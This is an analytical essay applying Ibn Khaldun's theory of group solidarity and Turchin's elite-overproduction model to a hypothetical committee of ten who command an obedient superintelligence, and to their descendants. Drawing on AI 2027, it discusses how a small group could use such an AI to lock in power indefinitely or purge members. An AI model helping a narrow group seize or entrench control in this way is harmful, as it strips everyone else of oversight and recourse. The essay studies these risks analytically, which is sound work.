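# Loss of Cohesion and Elite Overproduction in Ruling Groups, and the Heirs to Command of a Superintelligence

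## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Historians and political scientists have long asked why groups that hold supreme power so often break up from within, and whether the danger grows once the people who won the power have died. The same questions apply to a kind of group that does not exist yet. Suppose that ten people jointly command an AI that is far more capable than any person or organisation and obeys whatever its authorised commanders order. The ten took risks for one another while winning this position together, and they trust one another as a result. Forty years later most of them are dead, and their seats have passed to their children, to people they appointed, or to grandchildren who never faced a common danger. Would those heirs stay united, or would they split into factions and fight over the AI?

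Nobody has observed such a group, so any answer has to rest on argument from stated assumptions. The closest worked case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a piece of fiction written as a forecast. It describes an American AI project overseen by a committee of company leaders and government officials, which votes 6–4 to slow the project down. The committee later includes five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President, and ends up in control of a superintelligence. Its members are less promising candidates for lasting cohesion than the ten friends supposed above, because many were brought together by a forced merger of rival companies and a few fantasise about taking over the world. The story also ends around 2030, long before anyone could inherit a seat.

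There may never be ten commanders. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a plan in which the world spends a cautious decade solving the technical problems and spreading the technology's power widely. The question about heirs matters only if something like that doesn't happen.

### What holds a ruling group together

A ruling group is the people who together hold the highest power in a state or institution, along with the kin and allies who share in it. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* uses a narrower term, "ruling coalition", for the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. This report uses the broader term because the ten commanders have no dictator among them, at least at first.

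Cohesion is the ability of such a group to act as one. In practice, this means that members share the gains of power, so that nobody has more to win by breaking the group than by staying in it. They also keep their agreements with each other and do not call in outsiders against one another. This last restraint matters more than it may seem, because a member who is losing an argument can promise a general, a province or a foreign neighbour a reward for taking his side. Once he has done so, the other members need outside allies of their own, and the quarrel is no longer confined to the group.

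Rulers find it harder than almost anyone else to keep agreements with each other, because they have no court to settle their disputes as business partners do. Anyone strong enough to enforce a bargain between them would be the real ruler. Svolik treats this lack of an enforcer as one of two basic facts about dictatorship. The other is that violence is always available as the final way to settle a dispute. The lack of an enforcer seems to have large consequences. Of the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, Svolik could establish how 303 lost it. Insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

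Svolik's figures show that rulers who fall by force are mostly removed by insiders. They don't show how often ruling groups hold together, because Svolik left out leaders who died in office, lost a vote of a ruling body or handed power to an heir. He also counted leaders, not groups. When insiders depose a ruler, the group may be breaking up, or it may be uniting against a member who was taking too much.

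A faction is a part of the ruling group whose members act together against other members from one dispute to the next. For example, a group of ten has factions if the same six members meet before a vote and use their majority to cut the other four out of the next decision. A 6–4 vote is ordinary disagreement if the six are different people each time.

### Splintering, capture and replacement

Ruling groups can fail in different ways, which writers often fail to distinguish. Splintering happens when the group divides into factions that act against one another and none is strong enough to win quickly. Capture happens when one member gathers enough power to remove or subdue the rest. Replacement happens when outsiders take the group's place.

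Ibn Khaldun's *Muqaddimah*, an introduction to history finished in North Africa in 1377, describes all of these in the life of a single dynasty. The ruler comes to fear the relatives who share his name and his claim, so he kills or humiliates them. He surrounds himself with clients, who are less loyal than kin. Rebels, including some members of the ruling family, gather followers in remote regions, and the realm often splits into two or three. Eventually neighbouring peoples overrun what is left and found their own dynasty. So capture, splintering and replacement can be stages of one decline, each making the next more likely. They can also exclude each other, because a ruler who kills every rival ends faction for his own lifetime.

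Svolik offers an account of how one person can achieve capture even though nine others ought to be able to stop him. The leader takes slightly more than his agreed share. His allies could rebel, but they are not certain they would succeed, and the encroachment is small, so they let it pass. Each time this happens, they become a little weaker, and if he gets away with it several times, they can no longer stop him. Stalin began as the first among equals and ended with control over the fate of every Soviet official. Svolik thinks this path is rare, because the leader has to win several gambles in a row, but he finds it in all kinds of dictatorship. Inner circles seldom overthrow rulers who have completed it. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

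The distinction matters for the ten commanders because a safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing about another. A perfectly loyal robot army would keep outsiders from replacing the heirs, but it would not stop one heir from removing the other nine, and it would make this easier if that heir could command it alone. The group might then never splinter, but only because it had failed in another way, with one heir left.

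### Claimants, commanders and access

A position is a recognised place in the ruling group, such as a throne, a ministry or a seat on a committee. A claimant is a person who expects a share of power and has some recognised ground for expecting it, such as birth, training, long service or a promise. Peter Turchin, whose theory is discussed below, calls such people "elite aspirants". Claimants have a recognised ground that people who would merely like to rule lack, so others take their grievances seriously, and some will act on them.

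A succession rule settles who takes over a position and who does not. Those who do not are the larger part of the problem, because their number grows with each generation. If each of the ten commanders has two children, each of those children has two more, and no two of the families intermarry, there will be twenty children and forty grandchildren. With one heir to each seat, ten children go without, and in the next generation thirty grandchildren do. The group could instead seat all forty grandchildren, but each would then have one vote in forty, where each founder had one in ten.

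An obedient superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people that obeys its commanders, the people authorised to give it binding orders. This definition assumes that engineers have solved how to make such a system obey, which they have not. Commanders may have any of three kinds of access to the system: a say in its orders, a share of its work (such as its advice, its inventions or the labour of its robots), or the power to decide who else may command it.

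People who speak of sharing access to AI often mean sharing only the work it does. In *AI 2027*, the committee gives both major parties the same amount of help from the AI during an election. Neither party gains a vote on the committee, and any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules still needs the agreement of every committee member. Everyone's share of the work can grow as the machines multiply, but each person has less say in the AI's orders as more people get one. The power to admit and expel commanders is the most dangerous kind of access to lose, because whoever holds it can take away the other kinds.

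The top seat is what economists call a positional good, one whose supply cannot grow because its value lies in rank or exclusivity. Hirsch argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. *Polycentric status contests*, a more recent paper, adds that contests of this kind become more prominent as societies grow richer and basic needs are met. An obedient superintelligence could presumably give all forty grandchildren a palace and a long life, but it could not give them all the top seat. In *AI 2027*, everyone eventually has enough to live on, but Manhattan penthouses stay scarce, and the richest tycoon still ranks below the few people who control the AIs.

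### Four views, and where they part

The oldest of the four views is that ruling groups lose their solidarity over time. Ibn Khaldun called this solidarity *asabiyyah*. It lets a group act as one and lets its members risk themselves for each other. It develops through hardship and shared struggle, but comfort and rivalry for leadership then destroy it, and within three or four generations the dynasty has too little left to defend itself. On this view, the founders trusted one another because of experiences that their grandchildren will not have.

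Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin focus more on numbers than on character. Their structural-demographic theory traces political breakdown to popular hardship, competition within the elite and a weak treasury acting together, and Turchin has combined measures of the three into a single index of political stress. The part of the theory relevant to heirs is elite overproduction, in which claimants to elite positions increasingly outnumber the positions. Some of those shut out become a counter-elite and organise against those who hold the positions. This can happen without any decline in character, since forty brave and loyal grandchildren would still be competing for ten seats.

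A third group of writers explains the survival or collapse of ruling groups by their rules. A group may survive both weakening loyalty and too many claimants if everyone knows in advance who inherits and members can check that the others are keeping to the bargain. Svolik argues that committees and ruling councils with fixed membership and regular meetings help dictators and their allies share power, because they make attempts to take more power easier to see and so prevent needless clashes over misread intentions. The committee in *AI 2027* adopts a similar rule that lets every member read the logs of everything anyone asks the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against a colleague. The obvious difficulty is that such a rule may not last when nobody has authority over the people it binds.

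The newest view is that advanced AI would end the cycle by removing its causes. Rulers have always depended on people who might betray them. *AI 2027* suggests that whoever controlled a superintelligence could rely on a loyal AI security service and replace even the supporters who had helped them gain power. A committee that chose to keep its power could probably hold it indefinitely. This would be an example of what writers on AI call lock-in, where some feature of the world becomes very likely to last for a very long time. Most of this reasoning concerns threats from outside the ruling group. The scenario is less reassuring about threats from inside, since the committee might purge some of its own members along the way.

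The views differ on three points. The first is whether cohesion can be passed on. Ibn Khaldun thought it mostly cannot, but a believer in rules could reply that upbringing and institutions may unite the grandchildren as danger united the founders. The second is whether surplus claimants cause conflict or merely accompany it. If a society produces disappointed heirs for generations and stays at peace, something besides their number must determine when they fight. The third is whether either cause would still operate among the commanders of an obedient superintelligence, who would be richer and better protected than any earlier ruling group and would need other people far less.

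That need appears throughout the historical evidence. Ibn Khaldun says that royal authority rests on soldiers and the money that pays for them, and the dynasties he describes decay at these points as the troops lose their courage, the tax collectors enrich themselves and the border regions stop obeying. Modern dictators are in a similar position. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) report, as a central idea of recent research, that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle. Every group whose rise and fall anyone has studied needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and the heirs to a superintelligence might need none of them. It is hard to say in advance whether this would make the heirs more or less likely to stay united. A discontented heir would have no garrison to win over and no province to raise in revolt. But dependence on outsiders also gave past rulers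 a reason to stay on good terms with each other, since a divided court invited rebellion.

Ibn Khaldun considered a partly similar case, a very old dynasty that can do without solidarity. Its subjects have obeyed for so long that they can imagine nothing else, and hired soldiers are enough to keep order. He thought such a dynasty was safer from rebels than ever before, but he still expected it to waste away. Much of his account of decline concerns soldiers' pay and the cost of luxury. Rulers would not have to pay an army of machines, but someone would still have to supply it with chips and electricity.

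## Ibn Khaldun: solidarity wears out in three or four generations

Ibn Khaldun, who came from Tunis, knew ruling groups firsthand from serving several North African courts as an official and judge. Leezenberg (2024), in *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima, 1377*, recounts that the ruler of Fez imprisoned him on suspicion of treason in 1357, and that he had to flee the town of Bougie nine years later, after rebels killed its king. In the mid-1370s he withdrew to a remote fortress and worked on a chronicle, mainly of North African dynasties. In its introduction, the *Muqaddimah*, he tried to explain why such dynasties kept rising and falling.

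Ibn Khaldun's explanation depends on asabiyyah, which Franz Rosenthal translates into English as "group feeling". For him it means affection together with a willingness to fight and die for one another, so people who only like each other or profit from working together do not have it.

### Where asabiyyah comes from

Kinship is the best-known source of solidarity, or asabiyyah. People feel ashamed when someone wrongs a relative, and they want to step in. Ibn Khaldun attributes this to long familiarity, such as growing up together or having the same wet nurse, rather than to blood itself. He calls a pedigree imaginary, useful only because it brings people into close contact, and he says that a common ancestor known only from old records moves nobody. Clients (dependants who attach themselves to a family) can therefore come to share its asabiyyah, and after enough time almost everyone forgets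 that the clients came from elsewhere.

How close a client becomes to the ruling group depends heavily on when he joins. A client who joins a tribe before it wins power lives with its members almost as a relative, while one who joins afterwards meets a ruler with a rank to protect and remains an outsider. If this is right, appointment is a poor way for any ruling group to fill its empty seats. A commander whom the others appointed in the thirtieth year might be loyal, but he would have joined people who already held supreme power, and he would never have shared their danger.

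Hardship is another source of asabiyyah. Desert tribes have no walls or garrisons, so they survive only if their members defend each other. City people leave their defence to the government and obey its laws out of fear of punishment, which Ibn Khaldun thinks breaks their courage. He also thinks hardship can create asabiyyah where none existed. In his reading of the Exodus, the Israelites who left Egypt were too used to humiliation to conquer anything. After they had wandered in the desert for forty years, a new generation had grown up that had never known submission and was able to fight.

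Ibn Khaldun argues that religion strengthens asabiyyah by quieting jealousy and giving everyone the same aim. He uses this to explain how some 30,000 Muslims (by his figures) beat 120,000 Persians at the battle of al-Qadisiyyah. But he insists that religion cannot replace asabiyyah. He tells of a man who raised a following among the Ghumara, a Berber people, and took a town by force, but was dead forty days after he began his mission.

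### Why it wins power

Supreme power brings wealth, pleasure and honour, so people seldom give it up without a fight. Soldiers who will die for each other tend to beat soldiers who are each looking for a way to escape. Ibn Khaldun distinguishes a chief, whom people follow by choice, from a king, who can force them to obey. He assumes that a chief who sees a way to become a king will take it.

He also assumes that each family in a tribe has its own asabiyyah, and that the tribe will split unless one family's is stronger than all the others combined. He compares this to the physics of his day, in which elements in equal proportions could not mix. He adds that politics requires a single person in control. On this account, ten commanders with equal votes could stay together only if one of them came to dominate the rest, and they would face this problem even before any of them had an heir. Much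 of what Ibn Khaldun says about decline concerns what such a person does after gaining control.

### Two counts of generations

The *Muqaddimah* contains two counts of generations, which are easy to confuse because they overlap.

The count of four concerns the prestige of a single family. The man who builds the family's position knows what it took and keeps up the qualities that won it. His son learns those qualities from him directly, but less fully than if he had had to build the position himself. The grandson can only imitate and rely on tradition. The great-grandson believes that people respect him because of his birth. He shows contempt for the people whose support his family depends on, so they turn against him and give the leadership to another branch of the same kin. The group itself may survive, since only one family within it has lost the leadership. Ibn Khaldun applies this count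 to tribal chiefs and leading townsmen as well as kings.

Ibn Khaldun's count of three generations applies to a dynasty, by which he means the whole group that took power together. A dynasty usually lasts no more than three generations of forty years each, or about 120 years. The first generation is tough and shares its glory. In the second, one man has taken the glory for himself and the others have become used to obeying him, though they knew the founders and still hope to recover what they had. By the third generation, nobody remembers the founders' time. The descendants still have the founders' emblems and ride well, but they cannot defend themselves, and the ruler has to find other people to fight for him. Ibn Khaldun connects the two counts by saying that ancestral prestige disappears in the fourth generation because the dynasty has worn out after three.

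Ibn Khaldun gives little evidence for his numbers. He supports the forty-year generation with the story of the Israelites' wandering, and the physicians and astrologers of his time also considered 120 years the natural span of a human life. He doesn't list dynasties and calculate how long they lasted. His account of what each generation can know is much more persuasive than his numbers. A son can watch his father deal with allies who might leave, while a great-grandson has only ever met people who obey. This would be true whether a generation lasted forty years or twenty-five.

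### The five stages of a dynasty

Ibn Khaldun also divides the life of a dynasty into stages, usually no more than five, according to what the ruler is doing:

1. Conquest. The ruler takes power from the previous dynasty. He claims nothing for himself alone, because he still needs the people who fought beside him.
2. Exclusion. He gains full control over those people, shuts them out of power and recruits followers who will support him against them.
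3. Leisure. He collects taxes, puts up great buildings, gives generously and pays his soldiers every month. This is the last stage in which the ruler has complete authority.
4. Contentment. He lives at peace with other kings and copies his predecessors in everything, since he believes that any departure from tradition would ruin him.
5. Waste. He spends the treasury on pleasure, gives the great offices to favourites who cannot do the work, and turns on the men who served his predecessors. He loses soldiers because he has spent their pay.

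These stages don't match the generations one for one. Exclusion may begin under the founder or only under the second or third ruler, depending on how strongly the other families resist. By the stage of leisure, the ruler has already broken the group that put him in power, but a visitor could easily miss this because the treasuries are full and the troops are splendid. Ibn Khaldun grants that luxury does make a dynasty stronger for a time, because prosperous people have more children and attract more clients.

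### How the ruler destroys his own group

The ruler turns on his relatives because their solidarity, which won him his position, could give it to one of them instead. At first he only keeps them out of office, but once his envy turns to fear he begins to kill them. He gives the posts of minister, general and tax collector to clients who owe him everything. Ibn Khaldun regards this as the sign of a fatal illness in the dynasty, since the people the ruler has pushed aside hate him and wait for his luck to turn.

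A ruler who breaks up the group on purpose can destroy its solidarity while its members still remember everything. The right upbringing might preserve solidarity if it only faded as memories did. The group could tell the heirs what the founders went through, and perhaps make them go through something similar. But that would not help against such a ruler, and it might even make things worse, because cousins who are devoted to each other are more dangerous to him than cousins who barely speak. The ruler doesn't have to be wicked or foolish to do this, since he may have judged his own danger correctly and left his grandchildren to face the consequences.

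The process then repeats with the clients. They grow up alongside the ruling family and become almost as proud as its members, so a later ruler replaces them with newer men whose ties to him are weaker still. When a child inherits the throne, his guardian can keep him amused, keep his father's friends away from him and govern in his name. The guardian avoids taking the royal title because the ruling tribe would turn on him. Ibn Khaldun thinks a dynasty rarely escapes once its ministers control it.

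Luxury meanwhile softens the heirs, who grow up expecting others to look after them, and makes the army more expensive. If taxes bring in 100,000 coins a year and a soldier costs ten, the ruler can afford 10,000 soldiers. If soldiers grow used to a life that costs twenty coins, the same revenue pays for only 5,000. In the *Muqaddimah* the army shrinks in this way three or four times, until it is as small as it can be. The ruler tries to make up the difference with new duties, confiscations and forced sales to merchants, which ruin the trade he taxes.

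By this point little can stop others from taking over. Governors of distant provinces may stop obeying and found their own dynasties. Otherwise a people with fresh asabiyyah attacks from outside. It seldom wins quickly, because subjects are used to obeying the old dynasty, which still looks formidable. Ibn Khaldun notes that the supporters of the Abbasid family spent ten years or more in the province of Khurasan before they won.

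### The Khurasani soldiers and their sons

The Abbasids are a good test of the theory because historians can trace the descendants of the soldiers who brought them to power. In 749–750 an army from Khurasan, in what is now north-eastern Iran and the lands beyond it, overthrew the Umayyad caliphs and installed an Abbasid. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ʿAbbasid Caliphate*, the movement included both Persians and Arab settlers, and its leader Abu Muslim enrolled his men by locality instead of by tribe. Their solidarity came more from a shared cause and war than from kinship. In this respect they are more like ten friends who won power together than most of Ibn Khaldun's tribes are.

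The second caliph, Mansur, soon had Abu Muslim killed, but the ordinary soldiers did much better. *Slaves on Horses* (Crone 1980) describes how their descendants in Baghdad, the Abna or "sons", became an imperial aristocracy. They commanded the caliph's guard, often kept his seal and supplied the governors of Khurasan. The caliphs made some of them honorary relatives through fosterage, which closely matches what Ibn Khaldun says about wet nurses.

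Within two generations some of these families had little in common. Khalid ibn Barmak and Hanbal ibn Hilal both joined the revolution. Khalid's descendants became ministers who read Persian literature and sponsored Greek philosophy, while Hanbal's grandson, the religious scholar Ibn Hanbal, led the opposition to that kind of culture. The caliphs were also looking for other servants. Mahdi, who reigned from 775 to 785, formed an army out of his family's freed slaves and made many freedmen governors, which annoyed the Khurasanis. His son Harun al-Rashid reportedly recruited half a million Iranians as clients and moved about 20,000 of them to Baghdad. Crone observes that if these figures are roughly correct, the newcomers in the capital were as numerous as the Abna.

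Harun also divided the empire between his sons. When he died in 809, Amin became caliph in Baghdad and Ma'mun held Khurasan, and they were soon at war. The Baghdad Abna fought for Amin. Crone's *The ‘Abbāsid Abnā’ and Sāsānid Cavalrymen* (1998) reports that their leader, Ali ibn Isa, commanded 50,000 of them. They lost in 813 to an army from Khurasan, the province their own forefathers had come from. Encyclopaedia Iranica credits the Khurasani guards with helping Ma'mun win, which seems to put them on the other side. Most likely, the soldiers' descendants had divided by region, since Crone reports that some of the Abna in the east had joined a revolt against Baghdad before the war.

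After their defeat, the Abna led a rebellion in Baghdad that forced Ma'mun to return there in 819, and a caliph was still trying to use them against his Turkish troops in 870. Ma'mun's brother Mu'tasim, who reigned from 833 to 842, had built an army around Turkish slaves and housed them in a separate city so that they would depend only on him. Within about thirty years, the caliphs had lost control of them too.

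Much of this is what Ibn Khaldun would expect. The caliphs deliberately replaced the heirs of the men who had brought the Abbasids to power with dependants who had no standing of their own, and the dependants then took over. Ibn Khaldun himself says that Arab asabiyyah had gone by the time of the Abbasid caliph Mu'tasim and his son, and that one group of foreign clients after another then controlled the caliphs.

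Other parts of the story fit Ibn Khaldun's theory badly. The defeat came only 63 years after the revolution, about half the time he allows a dynasty. Luxury doesn't seem to have made cowards of the Abna, who fought on with the poor of Baghdad beside them. Crone explains their failure in terms of legitimacy. The revolution had promised a new age, but most of the empire never felt that one had come, so people outside Baghdad saw little reason to honour the sons of the men who had fought for it. The war began as a quarrel between two heirs to whom their father, Harun, had given separate territories, though he knew this could lead to war. And the Abna's eventual replacements were soldiers bought by the caliphs, not a hardy tribe that swept in from outside.

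It isn't even certain that solidarity faded. The name "Abna" is rare in the sources until the civil war, so the soldiers' grandsons may have begun to think of themselves as one group only when they were in danger. Zakeri has argued that their ancestors were cavalrymen of the old Persian empire, already a distinct class before the revolution, though Crone disputes this. If the grandsons did unite only under threat, a common danger can apparently bind people who never shared the founders' experience.

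How long a dynasty lasts also depends heavily on whether one counts the ruling family or the whole group that won power together. The Abbasid family held the caliphate for five centuries, often with very little power, until the Mongols killed the caliph in Baghdad in 1258. But the group that had won power together was in serious trouble within one lifetime, and the soldiers' descendants lost their dominant place within two generations.

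### Is it a law of history?

Ibn Khaldun generalised from the Maghreb of his day, which was unusual in having unstable governments in its cities and armed tribes in its mountains and deserts, so there was nearly always somebody ready to replace a failing dynasty. A country without such tribes might not go through the cycle at all. He more or less concedes this when he says that Egypt and Syria had no tribes left with asabiyyah of their own, and that Egypt's government was exceptionally peaceful. Only the last step of his theory, the overthrow, seems to depend on tribes, since a ruler can fear his cousins in any country. Without that step, the theory is weaker, because it predicts that a ruling group will decay but not that anyone will overthrow it.

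He also allows so many exceptions that his count is almost impossible to refute. A family may keep some prestige for five or six generations. A dynasty may outlive its 120 years if nobody attacks it, or if it has so many provinces that losing them takes a long time. A ruler may delay the dynasty's fall by recruiting tougher soldiers from outside. The order of events is easier to test than how long they take. For example, it would be strong evidence against the theory if rulers regularly fell to outsiders while they still shared power with the founders' families.

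The Ottomans ruled for about six centuries, five times as long as Ibn Khaldun's count of generations allows, and their officials were among his keenest readers. Leezenberg relates that in the seventeenth century, when the dynasty was already more than three hundred years old, writers such as Kâtip Çelebi and Na'îma used the *Muqaddimah* to explain what they saw as the empire's stagnation and to look for ways to postpone its decline. Ahmed (2025), in *Recontextualizing Ibn Khaldun*, adds that the theory lay behind some important Ottoman reforms.

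Ibn Khaldun would have given the reformers little encouragement. He says that clear-sighted statesmen often notice the symptoms of decline and try to cure them, but custom prevents them. A king who gave up his silks and mixed with ordinary people would look mad, and his subjects would stop fearing him. The Ottoman record suggests, however, that decline can be delayed for a very long time. The way the Ottomans settled their successions probably contributed to the delay.

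Scholars disagree about whether the *Muqaddimah* contains laws of history. Ibn Khaldun wanted to turn history from a collection of reports into a science that proved its conclusions from causes, as Aristotle had required. Aziz al-Azmeh, whose criticism Leezenberg summarises, argues that Ibn Khaldun failed because he wavers over what the causes are and because his central terms keep their loose everyday meanings. Leezenberg accepts much of this but finds the verdict too negative, since it doesn't explain why so many later readers, most of them administrators and advisers, found the book useful.

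French colonial officials drew on the Muqaddimah to justify their policies in Morocco, Marxists hailed Ibn Khaldun as a forerunner of historical materialism, and in 1983 Ronald Reagan cited him as an early supply-side economist. Ahmed complains that modern scholars have read the book through Western categories and focused on nomads and the rise and fall of dynasties, while mostly ignoring its account of leadership and of how power changes as it passes down the generations.

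The neglected part of Ibn Khaldun's account, that a ruler can have most to fear from people whose claim is as good as his own, is the part that bears on heirs. Al-Azmeh's criticism may damage it least. If Ibn Khaldun's causes are muddled, there is no reason to trust his estimate that a dynasty lasts 120 years. But his point about rivals can hold whether or not anyone has a science of history.

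## Goldstone and Turchin: more claimants than positions

The more relatives a ruler has with a claim as good as his own, the more he has to fear. A founder may have three or four such rivals and know them all well, while his great-grandson may have a hundred and recognise only some. Ibn Khaldun noticed that prosperous dynasties have many children, but he counted this as a temporary strength. The sociologist Jack Goldstone and the ecologist Peter Turchin, who developed structural-demographic theory, see it as a danger.

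### How population growth divides an elite

Goldstone wanted to know how governments with armies, large bureaucracies and great wealth could lose control of their countries. A riot or a coup involves one or two conflicts, but in a great revolution nearly everyone is fighting at once: elites against the state and each other, peasants against landlords, workers against employers. Revolutions also come in clusters. They broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another wave began in the late eighteenth. A foolish king or an expensive war might explain one revolution, but is unlikely to explain a whole cluster.

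Goldstone found his answer partly by accident. In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls that in 1978 he lost a teaching job because of a professor's bad back and had to teach on a course about American families instead. There he learned how much of American life the baby boom had affected, from housing and college places to public deficits and protest. He then spent several weeks in the library looking up older population figures. Population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he found between 1500 and 1900.

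Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) applied the idea to England, France, Turkey and China. When a farming population grows faster than its harvests, food prices and rents rise while wages fall. People without land move to the towns, where they are easier to organise and harder to control. Rising prices also hurt the state, because its customary taxes buy less each year while it has a larger army to pay. If it tries to collect more, elites and commoners both resist. The king of England was in this position before the revolution of 1640, and Goldstone attributes his trouble less to extravagance than to old revenues that had not kept up with inflation.

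Meanwhile, the elite keeps growing. Rising rents and expanding towns make some new families rich, and they want the rank that usually goes with money. A state that is short of revenue cannot create enough offices for them and for the children of the older families. In *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies*, Turchin (2009) summarises Goldstone's view that the competitors then form rival patronage networks, each trying to win the state's rewards for its own people.

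This would explain why supporters of the King and of Parliament in the English conflict came from the same regions and classes, and often from the same families. A war between an elite and outsiders should have divided people by wealth or birth. Goldstone's explanation is that competition for favour ran through every level of the English elite, so it divided people who were otherwise alike. A ruling group can unite against strangers who want its seats, but it will find that much harder when the people who want them are its own younger sons, who have brothers and friends on the inside.

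Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions and one of Goldstone's teachers, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel when population pressure rises. Goldstone replied to such critics that population growth affects politics through institutions. On this account, growth may do little political harm where a government can raise revenue and open up careers as fast as people need them, but it becomes dangerous where taxes, offices and ranks cannot adjust.

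### From a cause to a cycle

Goldstone explained how population growth leads to political breakdown. Turchin, who had spent his early career studying why animal populations boom and crash, asked how breakdown then affects the population. He was looking for a delayed effect, because without a delay the population would level off when the land ran out instead of cycling. In *Does History Cycle?*, Turchin illustrates the delay with mice and weasels. Weasels multiply while mice are plentiful, eat most of them and then starve, and the mice can recover only after that. The number of weasels is therefore a better guide to when the mice will crash than the number of years since the last crash.

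Turchin thinks political violence causes the delay in human societies. Civil war kills people directly, and refugees spread disease. Couples marry later and have fewer children. Farmers who fear attack work only the fields near a fortress, so the country can feed fewer people. All this can continue for decades after the original pressure has gone.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev modelled this process using population, the state's reserves and the intensity of internal war. As the population grows, each person produces a smaller surplus of food, and the state's revenue falls below its spending well before the land can support no more people. Once its reserves run out, the state can no longer suppress internal war, which then reduces both the population and the land people can safely use. Eventually the smaller population produces a surplus again and the state recovers. If population grows by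 1 or 2 per cent a year in good times, the cycle takes about 200 years, close to the cycles of two or three centuries that Turchin finds in European and Chinese population records.

This model contains no elites, so the account of claimants has to come from another model, which Turchin published in 2013. That model covers only the build-up to a crisis, because he deliberately left out the effects that would later reduce the violence.

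### The Political Stress Index

Goldstone had devised a single number for the pressure on a society, the Political Stress Indicator, also known as the Political Stress Index. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, kept its logic and changed its formulas. The index, written Ψ, is a product of three factors:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilisation potential, the pressure from ordinary people. EMP is elite mobilisation potential, the pressure from competition within the elite. SFD is state fiscal distress. Each has a formula of its own:

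- MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A. Here w is the relative wage, meaning a worker's wage divided by GDP per head. N is the total population, N_urb is the number of people living in cities, and A is the share of the population aged 20 to 29.
- EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is relative elite income, meaning average elite income divided by GDP per head. E is the number of people in the elite, and s is the number of government posts per head of population, so sN is the number of posts.
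- SFD = (Y/G) × D. Here Y is the government's debt, G is GDP, and D measures how far the public distrusts the government.

Elite mobilisation potential is the number of elite members per position, divided by their relative income. It rises when more people compete for each position or when their relative income falls.

Because the factors multiply, each one makes the others matter more. If all three start at 1 and then double, the index rises to 8, while a sum would only have gone from 3 to 6. Now suppose that popular anger and elite competition both rise from 1 to 10, but fiscal distress falls to 0.01. The index is still 1 (10 × 10 × 0.01). If any factor is near zero, the index will usually be near zero too. This is plausible, because angry workers and ambitious leaders achieve little without each other, especially against a solvent government that people trust.

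Turchin assumes this multiplication rather than deriving it, and he relaxed it in one of his two main applications. The United States had no fiscal crisis before its Civil War, so he held the fiscal factor constant instead of letting it lower the index.

The heirs to a superintelligence might well have no debts. Fiscal distress would then be zero, and so would Ψ, however many heirs there were. But the heirs could still fight each other. Ψ measures pressure towards revolution and civil war in a whole society, and a majority of a committee can purge the minority without an angry crowd or a national debt. For a small ruling group, the elite factor alone seems a better guide.

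### How low wages produce claimants

Elite numbers change partly through births and deaths and partly because people move in and out. Turchin puts both into one equation:

dE/dt = rE + μ₀N(w₀ − w)/w

The left side is the yearly change in elite numbers. On the right, r is the elite's own rate of natural increase, μ₀ sets how strongly social mobility responds to wages, and w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as enter it. When the relative wage falls below w₀, employers keep more of what their workers produce, and some commoners can become rich. Turchin supposes that in the American cities of the early nineteenth century these were mostly craftsmen who became manufacturers. When the relative wage rises above w₀, the last term turns negative, and people drop out of the elite.

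In *End Times*, Turchin (2023) calls the transfer from workers to the rich a "wealth pump". He believes one started in the United States in the late 1970s, when typical wages began to lag behind the economy. The gains went to the richest 1 per cent, especially the richest 0.01 per cent. The pump benefits the rich at first but later causes them trouble, because it keeps creating wealthy and ambitious people while the number of top positions in politics and business stays the same.

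A second equation explains the delay. Relative elite income is

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ is the share of the population that works, about one half, and e is the elite's share of the population. The top of the fraction is what remains after workers have received their wages, and the elite divides this among its members.

Suppose the elite is 1 per cent of the population and w is 1. Relative elite income is then 0.5/0.01, or 50 times GDP per head. If w falls to 0.8, relative elite income rises to 60 and elite mobilisation potential falls by a sixth. Lower wages calm the elite at first, but they also let more people join it. With the values Turchin uses for America before the Civil War (μ₀ = 0.002 and w₀ = 1), the elite's share of the population grows by 0.05 percentage points a year and reaches 2 per cent after twenty years. Relative elite income is then 30, there are twice as many elite members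 for each post, and elite mobilisation potential is more than three times what it was at the start.

In this model, each new member of the elite both competes for posts and takes a share of the elite's income. If wages and the number of posts per head stay the same, doubling the elite's share of the population therefore quadruples elite mobilisation potential.

The average also hides a growing gap within the elite. Turchin expects a few people to take more and more as competition increases, while large parts of the elite fall behind. Competitive display also raises the income people think they need to keep their rank. Heirs could therefore be far richer than their grandparents and still believe they were losing rank.

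### Ten positions and 2,560 claimants

Wages would matter much less in a ruling group that admitted nobody but its own descendants. The second term of the elite equation would disappear, and the number of claimants would depend entirely on births. The arithmetic for ten positions and ten founding families is simple. If every descendant has the same number of heirs and marries outside the group, the numbers in each generation are as follows:

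| Generation | One heir each | Two heirs each | Four heirs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Children | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Grandchildren | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Great-grandchildren | 10 | 80 | 640 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 10 | 160 | 2,560 |

After four generations, each position has 16 claimants if everyone has two heirs, and 256 if everyone has four. The table leaves out living older relatives, so the true numbers would be somewhat higher.

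More money could remove only part of this pressure. With 160 claimants, there would be sixteen heirs per position. If the group's total income stayed the same relative to GDP per head, each heir would have a sixteenth of a founder's relative income, and elite mobilisation potential would rise to 256 times its starting value. If that total grew sixteenfold, each heir would be as rich as a founder, but elite mobilisation potential would still be sixteen times its starting value.

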